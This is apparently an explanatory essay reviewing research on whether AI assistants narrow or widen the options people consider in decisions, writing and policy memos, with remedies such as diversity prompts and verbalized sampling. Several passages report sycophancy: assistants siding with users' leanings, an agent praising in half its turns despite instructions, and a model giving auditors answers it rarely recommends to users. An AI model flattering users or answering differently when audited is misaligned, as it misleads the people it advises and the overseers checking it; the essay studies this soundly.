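The advice was still one-sided. On average, 62% of the considerations the AI raised supported the user's leaning. Conlon and Schwardmann listed 201 considerations for the 30 decisions. Their estimates imply that the ordinary AI raised about 40% of those in favour of a user's leaning and 26% of those against it. With the more sycophantic instructions, the figures were about 45% and 15%, and the two groups of users no longer moved measurably closer together.

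An assistant can flatter someone and still mention some of the points against her view. It is less clear whether those points were new to the participants, because nobody asked them what they had already considered. If people tend to overlook points against their own view, those points should have influenced participants more than supporting ones did, but Conlon and Schwardmann found no sign of this.

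The AI did seem to give people useful information, since they solved problems with a correct answer more accurately after the ordinary chat. These results probably apply to other assistants too. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models, and every model favoured the user's side, though about three-quarters did so less than the ordinary AI in the experiment.

The experiment can't show whether the advice added or removed options, because participants chose from fixed scales. In the giving task, they could send a stranger any part of $3 but could not propose another use for the money. The gap may have shrunk because both groups understood the problem better, or because both moved towards an answer the AI gives to nearly everyone. In the second case, people's choices could have become less varied overall even if each person heard something new. The group averages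 don't show how much people within each group differed.

Advice may also have little effect on what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered people in a real lottery for £97 and asked how much they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The study had 572 people, including the human advisers. On average, people pledged £25.8 after talking to the AI, £28.3 after talking to a person and £30.4 without advice, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

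This is only weak evidence that the AI made no difference. The reported test implies a 95% confidence interval from about £10 less than people gave without advice to about £1 more. The average could also have stayed the same because some people gave more and others gave less. Participants could not choose another charity or another way to help.

The AI's recommendations are more informative. When Maier and colleagues asked the model directly how to divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversations where it suggested an amount, the average was £36.7, almost the same as the £35.9 that human advisers suggested. It seems to have adapted to the people it was advising. It affirmed what the user wanted to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, and never openly challenged a user. Auditors who ask a model for its own answer may therefore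 get one that it rarely recommends to users.

### Careers, money, health and relationships

People said they had followed AI advice on their health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations, according to research by Luettgau and colleagues cited in *Tailored to you* (2026). *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), a study of how people take subjective personal questions to AI, found that those who treated the model as an oracle changed their decisions more. Neither finding shows how many alternatives people considered.

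The closest thing to a direct test is a randomised trial on careers, which Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2026) describe in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*. Young adults spent four days reflecting on their plans, either by talking with an agent built on GPT-4o or by writing answers to nearly the same questions in a survey. In the larger of the trial's two studies, which 224 people completed, the agent's users scored higher than the survey group a month later for exploring careers in breadth, though the standardised effect was small (0.13). They had also finished the programme slightly less committed to a career and slightly more doubtful.

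This result suggests that the agent left people's options more open than writing alone did, though a programme meant to help people settle on a career might count that as a failure. It is one result among many outcomes, and it comes from a survey scale, so we don't know whether anyone could name more careers. Both groups also worked through questions designed to make them explore, which someone who just asks a chatbot which job to take doesn't do.

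Nepal and colleagues also coded all 17,930 turns of the trial's conversations. The agent had instructions not to flatter people and to challenge them gently, but it praised them in half of its turns and almost never challenged them. It also kept asking for a decision when people hesitated, and the people it pressed most often were the most doubtful by the end. The pressure may have caused the doubt, but doubtful people also hesitate more, which would have prompted the agent to ask again.

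In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension among eleven products, with a bonus that depended on how well the investments performed. Each participant then saw an AI recommendation for either a risky portfolio concentrated in a few products or a safer one spread more widely, and could revise their choice. About 81% revised it, and nearly all of those moved towards the recommendation, typically about halfway.

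People who were recommended the risky portfolio ended up holding fewer products than those who were recommended the safer one. Overall, about 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried over into people's final portfolios. Both recommendations came from AI, so the difference in breadth came from the content of the advice. But because everyone got advice, the experiment can't show whether either group chose a narrower portfolio than it would have without advice. Participants could also see all eleven products throughout, so someone who held only four may have considered and rejected the other seven.

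The nearest evidence on health choices comes from which energy drink people chose after a Google search. There seems to be no experiment on whether an assistant changes the range of treatments patients think of or the questions they take to their doctors.

There is no direct evidence on relationship choices either. Conlon and Schwardmann cite an experiment by Cheng and colleagues in which people were less willing to repair a conflict after talking to an AI told to be sycophantic than after talking to one told not to be. An AI that always took their side may have kept people from thinking of apologising, but they may also have considered it and decided against it. The experiment had no group that thought the conflict over without AI, so it doesn't show whether ordinary use of an assistant adds or removes options.

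### Letting it choose

When a user delegates a decision, the assistant's preferences matter more than its persuasiveness. In *The Basic B**** Effect*, Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025) studied how delegation affects the *distinctiveness* of a person's choices, or how far they depart from what is popular, and the diversity of each person's own choices.

Their first study used the Facebook pages that 1,000 Americans had followed. The researchers drew 100 pages for each person, arranged them in 50 random pairs and had GPT-4o choose one page from each pair. A generic agent was given no information about the user, while a personalised one was given the user's age, gender, ten other pages they followed and a summary of their posts. Both agents favoured more popular pages, the generic one more strongly. Both also chose a less even mix of topics, and this effect was stronger for the personalised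 agent.

The researchers compared the agents' choices with a "human" baseline that they made by picking a page at random from each pair, not by having a person choose. Since the user already followed both pages, a random pick preserves the mix of topics in her profile. Almost any consistent chooser, including the user herself, would narrow that mix.

Suppose 60% of her pages are about music and 40% are about sport. If she picked at random from each pair, her choices would keep the same 60 to 40 split. But if she slightly prefers music and always chooses it over sport, she will pick a sport page only when both pages are about sport, which happens in 16% of pairs. Music will then make up 84% of her choices, and their entropy will fall from 0.97 bits to 0.63. The study would show a loss of diversity even though she made every choice herself.

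Comparing the two agents with each other avoids the random baseline, but their instructions also differed. The researchers asked the generic agent for a recommendation and told the personalised one to consider what "aligns most with their preferences". An agent that follows that instruction well should pick a narrower set. The first study therefore shows how the agents choose but doesn't measure what people lose by using them.

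The second study is a better test because it uses real human choices. On a mock streaming or shopping site, 348 people each picked 10 to 15 items from catalogues of 150 films, books and podcasts, making 12,097 choices in all. Agents running on GPT-5 mini then picked the same number of items for each person. A personalised agent had either a summary of the person's ChatGPT history or the person's own picks from the same catalogue. The table shows, in standard deviations, how far the agents' choices differed from people's own.

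| Agent | Distinctiveness | Spread across topics | Variety of descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, all items at once | −1.42 | +0.25 | +0.26 |
| Generic, one item at a time | −1.57 | −0.69 | −0.13 |
| Personalised from ChatGPT history, all at once | +0.48 | No clear difference | −0.17 |
| Personalised from ChatGPT history, one at a time | +0.37 | −0.14 | −0.38 |
| Personalised from earlier picks, all at once | −0.13 | No clear difference | −0.27 |
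| Personalised from earlier picks, one at a time | +0.32 | −1.36 | −0.94 |

Matz told CBS News that AI "homogenizes decisions" (*AI could make people dull, one scientist fears. Here's why*). This fairly describes the generic agent's effect across people. Its instructions were the same for everyone apart from the number of items, so it probably picked many of the same films for all 348 people. But when it chose the whole set at once, each person got a more varied selection than they had made for themselves. By contrast, the agent that used people's ChatGPT history chose less popular items than people chose themselves, but the items' descriptions were less varied.

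Choosing one item at a time narrowed the selection in every version, probably for different reasons. The generic agent saw only the remaining titles and not its earlier picks, so it couldn't balance the set. The agent that worked from earlier picks added each new choice to the person's history, so one thriller could lead to another. That agent also had to avoid everything the person had already chosen, which makes its comparison with people's own choices less exact. Even so, the difference between choosing items all at once and one at a time is large. Many real agents will choose one at a time, such as when they book one restaurant this week and another the next.

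People who picked an unusually varied set of films were generally no more likely than others to get a varied set from their personalised agent, unless the agent had access to their earlier picks.

The participants did not say which titles they had considered. They also did not live with an agent's choices, so the study can't show whether people's own tastes would narrow over time.

Matz and colleagues also tested a much weaker form of help. Before people made their own choices, the software put the items in random order, in an order that GPT-5.2 predicted a general audience would like, or in an order it had tailored to the person. The order made almost no difference to how distinctive or varied people's choices were. The only detectable effect was that people who saw the personalised order chose slightly more popular items than people who saw the random one. However, everyone could still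 browse all 150 items and had to choose at least ten, whereas a tenant who asks an assistant for somewhere to live and gets three flats can't browse the rest.

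## How to keep the range of options wide

Warning people that an assistant was biased did not stop it from shifting their opinions, so telling them to watch for missing options may not help much either. Changing when the assistant contributes and what it offers seems more promising. Users can do some of this, designers can build it into the software, and developers can change the model. Most trials of these remedies measured how similar people's work was, not how many options they considered.

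### What users can do

The simplest precaution is to list some options before opening the assistant. A tenant writing about housing might first list a rent cap, a tax on empty flats and a licensing scheme, which she might not have thought of if a suggestion had ended her search early. If the assistant then suggests a sentence about building permits that makes licensing harder to remember, it is still on her list.

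*Creative Momentum Transfer* describes an experiment in which 247 people proposed solutions to plastic pollution over two rounds, with AI suggestions arriving either at the start or partway through. Early suggestions made the proposals more creative, but people stayed closer to the AI's ideas. Late suggestions led people to change direction and think more divergently, and their final proposals were still better than those of people without AI.

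Li and colleagues studied when to use AI in the writing process by dividing the work on stories between people and GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. Each story went through a plan, a draft and two rounds of review and revision. The average embedding distance between stories written from the same prompt was about 0.53 when people did everything and 0.19 when the AI did. When people did one job and the AI did the rest, the distance between the final stories was 0.40 if people revised, 0.36 if they planned, 0.28 if they drafted and 0.21 if they reviewed.

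Reviewing probably added so little diversity because the AI made few of the changes that people asked for. Revising added the most because no AI edited the text afterwards, but it seemed to lower quality somewhat. Raters gave those stories an average of 4.54 out of 7 for creativity, compared with 5.33 for stories that people reviewed, although that gap could be due to chance. Planning kept creativity near the level of the all-AI stories, and most of the diversity it added remained after the AI's later revisions.

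For the tenant, this suggests choosing the remedies herself, letting the assistant draft the letter, and checking that her remedies are still in it. The experiment is only a loose parallel, because different people did each job and nobody was making a decision. No experiment seems to have compared how many options people consider when they list their own first with how many they consider when they open the assistant first. The advice is therefore untested, but following it takes only a few minutes. The main risk is that someone who has written down three remedies feels she has finished looking.

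After seeing the assistant's ideas, the user can ask what is missing and who would propose it. A landlord, a builder and someone facing eviction would probably give different answers about rents. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) advises policymakers to work out which groups and ideas a model is likely to under-represent, then look for them in other sources. The principles are guidance rather than the result of a trial, but the reasoning is sound because a model can't reliably list what its training data left out.

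Consulting a different kind of source widens the range of options more than consulting a second chatbot. When researchers asked models from five companies for varied essays on newspaper debates, the models together still missed about a quarter of the human writers' main arguments. A tenant facing eviction would probably learn more from a tenants' association or a neighbour who has been through one. Talking to people takes hours, so it makes sense for important decisions but not for every email.

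### How designers can present ideas

Bhat and colleagues recommend separating help with expressing an idea from help with finding one. They suggest showing inline suggestions only when the writer's direction is clear, and moving suggestions that could change the topic or position to a sidebar for the writer to consult when she chooses. They also suggest offering several candidates and showing how each would change the surrounding text. They based these proposals on their interviews and logs and have not tested them.

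It is hard to tell when a writer's direction is clear. The remedy is still open after "The council should" but settled after "The council should license". Software could withhold suggestions when the model's likely continuations lead to different remedies. But a post-trained model might give "build" a 90% probability after "The council should", and the software would then treat an open question as settled. It would be safer to wait until the writer has named a remedy, although a writer who got stuck before then would have to open the sidebar for help.

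Showing a writer several suggestions widens the choice only if the suggestions differ in substance. Three sentences that make the same point about building permits, for example, give the writer only one option. Each extra suggestion also takes time to read, and writers in the 2023 experiment on social media already had suggestions on their screens for nearly two minutes of a four-minute task.

#### Questions instead of answers

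An assistant can also ask questions that prompt users to develop their own ideas. Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Partnering with Generative AI*, asked 486 people to invent new uses for the sensors in cars. The AI asked some people questions, offered others suggestions and rewrote the ideas of a third group. The remaining participants used an ordinary chatbot or worked without AI. Four people who worked on innovation at a car manufacturer rated the ideas, and the researchers measured diversity as each idea's average distance from the centre of its group's other ideas.

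| Type of help | Expert rating | Diversity | Mental effort, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 2.96 | 0.379 | 60 |
| Suggestions | 2.78 | 0.333 | 58 |
| Rewriting | 3.11 | 0.309 | 41 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 2.70 | 0.378 | 50 |
| No AI | 2.68 | 0.343 | 57 |

People who answered the AI's questions produced better ideas than people without AI, and more varied ones than people whose ideas the AI rewrote. They found the task only slightly more demanding than people working alone did, but much more demanding than the rewriting group did. Answering questions therefore didn't offer the saving in effort that makes rewriting attractive.

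In a sample of the conversations, 90% of people in the rewriting group accepted the AI's version without adding anything. In the questions group, by contrast, one person proposed using car cameras for video calls, then expanded the idea to detecting threats after the AI mentioned that the cameras could see in low light.

The evidence that questions preserve diversity is mixed. In this experiment, they did no better than the ordinary chatbot. In a second one, in which 640 people invented products for students, the chatbot's users had more varied ideas than the question group. Questions again did better than a single AI rewrite, but not measurably better than a version in which people chose among the AI's suggestions in several steps. Some of the similarity within the rewriting group may also reflect the AI's wording. Because each person submitted only one idea, the experiments can't show whether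 questions lead anyone to consider more options.

An open question, such as "Who besides the council could act?", is probably more likely than one with fixed choices to lead the tenant to a new remedy.

#### Two assistants with different roles

Kumar and colleagues tested whether a second assistant keeps writers' ideas different from one another. Participants wrote alone, with either Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2, or with both models in different roles. For argumentative essays, one model gave counterarguments and worked on persuasiveness, while the other worked on logic and evidence. For creative essays, one worked on imagination and voice and the other on structure. The researchers chose at random which model took which role.

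With two assistants, the average similarity between key points was 0.737, close to the 0.735 for people writing alone and lower than the 0.748 with one assistant. Essays improved by 0.33 points on a five-point scale with one assistant and by 0.23 with two, but the difference between those gains could be due to chance.

This is encouraging but not conclusive. The most important comparison, between one assistant and two, fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.065). Kumar and colleagues also added the second model and the specialised roles at the same time, so we don't know which helped. If the roles did, one model playing both might work as well and cost less.

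People with two assistants more often felt overwhelmed or confused. One participant said that getting suggestions from both made them "less focused and less sure about my direction". Participants had only five minutes per essay, so two assistants might be easier to manage on a longer task. A designer could also let writers call on the second assistant after they have dealt with the first one's comments.

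Unlike these extra steps, changing the default doesn't depend on users making an effort. In one experiment on search, people who got balanced answers without asking for them found those answers just as useful as ordinary ones.

### Prompts that ask for variety

A *diversity prompt* asks a model for several answers that differ as much as possible. It works partly because the model can see its earlier answers and avoid repeating them. If 50 tenants each ask for one remedy, the model answers each tenant without seeing what it told the others. *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (Troshin and Fokkens, 2025) compared separate requests with asking for all the answers at once and asking for them one after another. Both of these methods produced more diverse answers than separate requests did, with comparable quality.

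A prompt for varied ideas should specify what kind of difference matters. A request for "ten different ideas about rents" could produce ten ways to build homes. Asking for ten remedies that work through different mechanisms, including at least one that changes the law and one that needs no public money, rules out such a list. Asking for variety still can't supply experience or facts that the model lacks.

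Another approach is to have the model brainstorm before it answers. Peter and colleagues told four models from leading companies to think of very different climate solutions and then pick one. This made renewable energy slightly less dominant and led to a few more mentions of political and economic change, which post-training had suppressed. Most answers still left those topics out, however, and clean transport became less common. The audit counted only the final answer. A user who asks to see the brainstormed list could keep options that the model discards.

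*Gacha Decoding* (2026) describes a version of this that uses two requests. The software first generates a short plan at a high *temperature*, which makes unlikely tokens more likely to be chosen. It then writes out the plan at the normal temperature. For rents, the plan might be "license landlords", which the second request would turn into a readable proposal. Using the high temperature only for the plan makes sense because, according to research that Li and colleagues cite, raising the temperature makes text only slightly more novel but noticeably less coherent.

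Giving the AI different personas can also vary the starting point. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) followed the design of Doshi and Hauser's story experiment but drew the plots from ten AI personas, and concluded that varied personas can reduce convergence. It analysed only 97 stories, about 32 per group, so it could easily have missed some remaining convergence.

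Li and colleagues also gave their AI agents different personas, which made the stories more diverse, though still less diverse than those by people. A persona may change a model's voice more than its knowledge. A model told to answer as a plumber, for example, might recommend the same building permits in a plumber's words. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that having a model think in a mixture of languages broadens the cultural knowledge and values in its answers, so this method may bring in material that an English-speaking persona would not.

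Assistants that search the web need to look for a wider range of pages, in addition to being prompted for variety. *DIVERGE* (2026), which presents a search method for open-ended questions, reports that adding diversity prompts to ordinary retrieval gave unsatisfactory results. If all the retrieved pages are about rent caps, asking for variety will mostly produce variations on caps.

#### Verbalized sampling

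In verbalized sampling, the user asks a model for several answers and the probability of each. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives a prompt for five responses sampled at random from the full range of possible answers. A variant limits the responses to those with a probability below 0.10, which steers the model towards unusual ones.

The method starts from an explanation of why post-trained models repeat themselves. Zhang and colleagues propose that the people who rate answers tend to prefer familiar text. To test this, they took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. Raters tended to find an answer more helpful when a base model assigned it a higher probability than the other answer in the pair. Equally correct answers can still differ in clarity, so some of this preference may be for better writing.

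If training rewards typical text, the best response for the model to learn follows this pattern:

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^γ × exp(r(y) / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Here π₀(y) is the base model's probability of giving answer *y*, r(y) is how good the answer really is, α is how strongly raters favour typical text, and β is how strongly training keeps the model close to the base model. If α is above zero, then γ is above 1 and common answers become more likely at the expense of rare ones.

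Suppose a rent cap, a tax and a licence are equally good, and the base model proposes them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. If γ is 3, cubing each share and rescaling the results to total 100% gives the post-trained model's shares, which are 89% for the cap, 11% for the tax and 0.4% for the licence.

Verbalized sampling avoids this by asking the model for a distribution of answers, since the most typical response to that request is a varied list. The most typical response to "What should the council do?" may be a single option, such as a cap. When asked to name a US state, models kept naming California and Texas. When asked for states with probabilities, Claude 4 Sonnet gave figures close to how often each state appears in a large collection of training text.

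In creative writing, the method made output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as an ordinary request and recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity. Human ratings improved by 25.7%, and larger models benefited more. Asking for too many answers at once lowered quality, so it's better to make several requests for about five answers each.

Asking for a list of answers may matter more than asking for their probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a plain request for all the answers to simple questions. With up to 50 answers from GPT-4o, the plain request reached 89.8% coverage and a version with probabilities reached 84.3%. With a small Llama model, the figures were 88.6% and 89.8%. Zhang and colleagues found that verbalized sampling had a clearer advantage over plain lists in creative writing, so its benefit may depend on the task.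 Policy questions resemble both kinds of task, since they have known answers and room for new ones.

The probabilities can also mislead users. If a model puts 0.05 beside licensing, the number is at best an estimate of how often the model would give that answer, and it doesn't measure whether licensing works. An assistant that shows users the list should probably hide the numbers.

### How developers can change the model

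Ordinary post-training scores each answer separately, so a model that recommends the same good policy 50 times can get the top score every time. To reward variety, developers can have the model answer one request several times and make each answer's score depend on the others. If six of eight answers recommend a rent cap, each of those six might earn a smaller bonus than a lone answer that recommends licensing. *Sample What You Say* (2026) notes that several recent methods use rewards that depend on a group of answers. The bonus should go only to answers that meet a quality standard, because nonsensical answers often differ from the rest and would otherwise earn it too.

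*Sample What You Say* addresses a related problem, that models often can't follow proportions they have stated. A model might say it will suggest caps, permits and licences equally often, then suggest caps nearly every time. Training it to match the stated proportions could help in a city where each tenant sees a single inline suggestion. Different tenants would then see different remedies, which would widen the collective range without giving anyone more to read.

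More variety is not always better, even when human writing is the standard. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that models can be less diverse or more diverse than the texts they should resemble, depending on the model and the data. Further training on example texts can correct either problem. Developers can therefore aim for a specific level of variety, such as the range of remedies in letters that tenants write without AI. But a model could match that range with vague or unworkable proposals, so developers would also need people to rate the proposals. The evidence on quality is stronger for verbalized sampling, which improved human ratings without reducing factual accuracy.

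Specialised models may also help keep the range of options wide. In Peter and colleagues' audit, ClimateGPT kept more of the base models' variety than general assistants did, although it too neglected alternative economic systems. The audit included only one such model and didn't compare the quality of its proposals, so it can't show that specialisation generally helps. A council would also have to pay for a housing model and keep it up to date. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* proposes a cheaper approach, using software that learns which existing model to use for each request.

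### Which options deserve a place

Peter and colleagues warn that maximising diversity could bring back the harmful views that post-training is meant to remove. Asked for unusual ways to lower rents, for example, a model might propose barring foreign families from the city. Zhang and colleagues found that verbalized sampling didn't make models less safe, but safety tests mostly cover dangerous content and could miss a discriminatory policy written in polite language. A person therefore still needs to check the model's suggestions.

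*False balance*, a different risk, occurs when a text presents claims as equally credible although the evidence strongly favours one of them. Listing an option only means that someone might reasonably want to discuss it, so an assistant can include a policy that failed in several cities as long as it reports the failures. It shouldn't praise that policy as much as one that worked, or invent an advantage to fill out a table.

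Someone still has to decide what is reasonable, and Peter and colleagues leave that question open. They suggest only that people define terms like "valuable" and "harmful" for a particular context, such as climate policy or children's education.

Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, propose a voting rule for a related problem, choosing one statement as common ground from a huge pool that an AI could generate. The rule gives every group a veto in proportion to its size. A group T, out of *n* voters, can block option *a* if all its members prefer every option in some set S to *a*, and

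μ(S) > 1 − |T|/n + ε

where μ(S) is the share of the pool that S makes up and ε is a margin that makes blocking harder.

Suppose the pool contains ten equally common policies, ε is 0 and landlords make up 30% of voters. The landlords can block licensing if they all prefer the same eight policies to it, because those eight make up 80% of the pool and they need more than 70%. A group of 10% of voters could not block it, because they would need more than 90% of the pool and the other nine policies make up exactly 90%.

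This protects minorities when a city wants a statement that represents everyone. It would be too strict for deciding what people may discuss, because landlords could rule out licensing before tenants had argued for it.

The rule's results also depend on which proposals are in the pool. If the AI writes 80 versions of a rent cap and 20 other proposals, a 30% minority of voters who prefer every version of the cap to licensing could block licensing because near-duplicates fill most of the pool. Chooi and colleagues therefore want a pool that voters broadly accept. They suggest drawing it from a base model or having a model answer from the perspective of randomly chosen voters. For a list of options, it would be simpler to let residents add their own and to require a published reason for each removal.

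### A policy memo from start to finish

Suppose an official at the tenant's council has a week to write a memo on rising rents. The official first asks two colleagues an open question, "What could the council do about rising rents?" All three then spend 20 minutes listing remedies separately, without AI. Their combined lists contain a rent cap, faster permits, a tax on empty flats, new council homes and housing vouchers.

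The official then asks an assistant for 15 remedies that work through different mechanisms, without showing it the team's list, which could steer its answers. Several of the 15 are the same idea in different words, and merging them leaves eight, five of which the team already had. The new ones are converting offices into flats, a mediation service for landlords and tenants, and a scheme that matches lodgers with people who have spare rooms. In a second request, the official pastes in the combined list and asks what is missing and who would propose it. The assistant mentions people facing eviction but adds no new remedy.

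Based on that answer, the official reads 30 letters from tenants and calls a lawyer who represents people in eviction cases. The tenants propose licensing landlords, and the lawyer proposes free legal help at eviction hearings. The list now has ten remedies.

Ten remedies are more than five, but the team might have thought of more in the same time without the assistant. Two further lists help check this. A housing adviser in another city, who has seen none of the work, writes a reference list of 12 remedies. A colleague who hasn't seen the assistant's answers spends as long looking for further remedies as the official spent with the assistant.

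| Remedies from | Number of remedies | Coverage of the adviser's list |
|---|---|---|
| The team alone | 5 | 4 of 12 |
| The team and the assistant | 8 | 6 of 12 |
| The team and the colleague's extra search | 7 | 6 of 12 |
| The team, the assistant, the letters and the lawyer | 10 | 8 of 12 |

In this example, the assistant added one more remedy than the colleague but covered no more of the adviser's list. The letters and the lawyer clearly widened the range. One memo is weak evidence, since the colleague may have done unusually well. A council that writes 40 such memos a year could randomly choose which teams use an assistant, give every team the same amount of time, and compare average coverage with and without it. The council should also compare the memos with one another, in case the assistant adds the same three remedies to every one.

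Next, the official removes remedies that the council can't adopt. If only parliament can cap rents, the official takes the cap off the shortlist and gives the reason in one line of the memo. Someone else should review these decisions, preferably someone who might want a remedy the official dislikes.

Councillors won't read ten full analyses, so the memo examines four remedies in detail and gives each of the others a sentence. The official can use an assistant to improve the prose, then check the edited memo against the shortlist, because an AI revision can turn a specific proposal into a general remark.

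A memo can also list four remedies and seriously discuss only one. The effective number of options gives a rough check. If permits take up 70% of the analysis and the other three remedies 10% each, the effective number is about 2.6 rather than 4. The imbalance may be justified if the evidence for permits is much stronger, in which case padding the other sections to raise the number would create false balance. But if the official just found more text about permits, the other remedies need more research.

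A week after the councillors read the memo, the official asks them to name, without looking at it, the remedies they are considering. If most of them name only permits, the memo has not widened the range of options they consider, even if it lists many.
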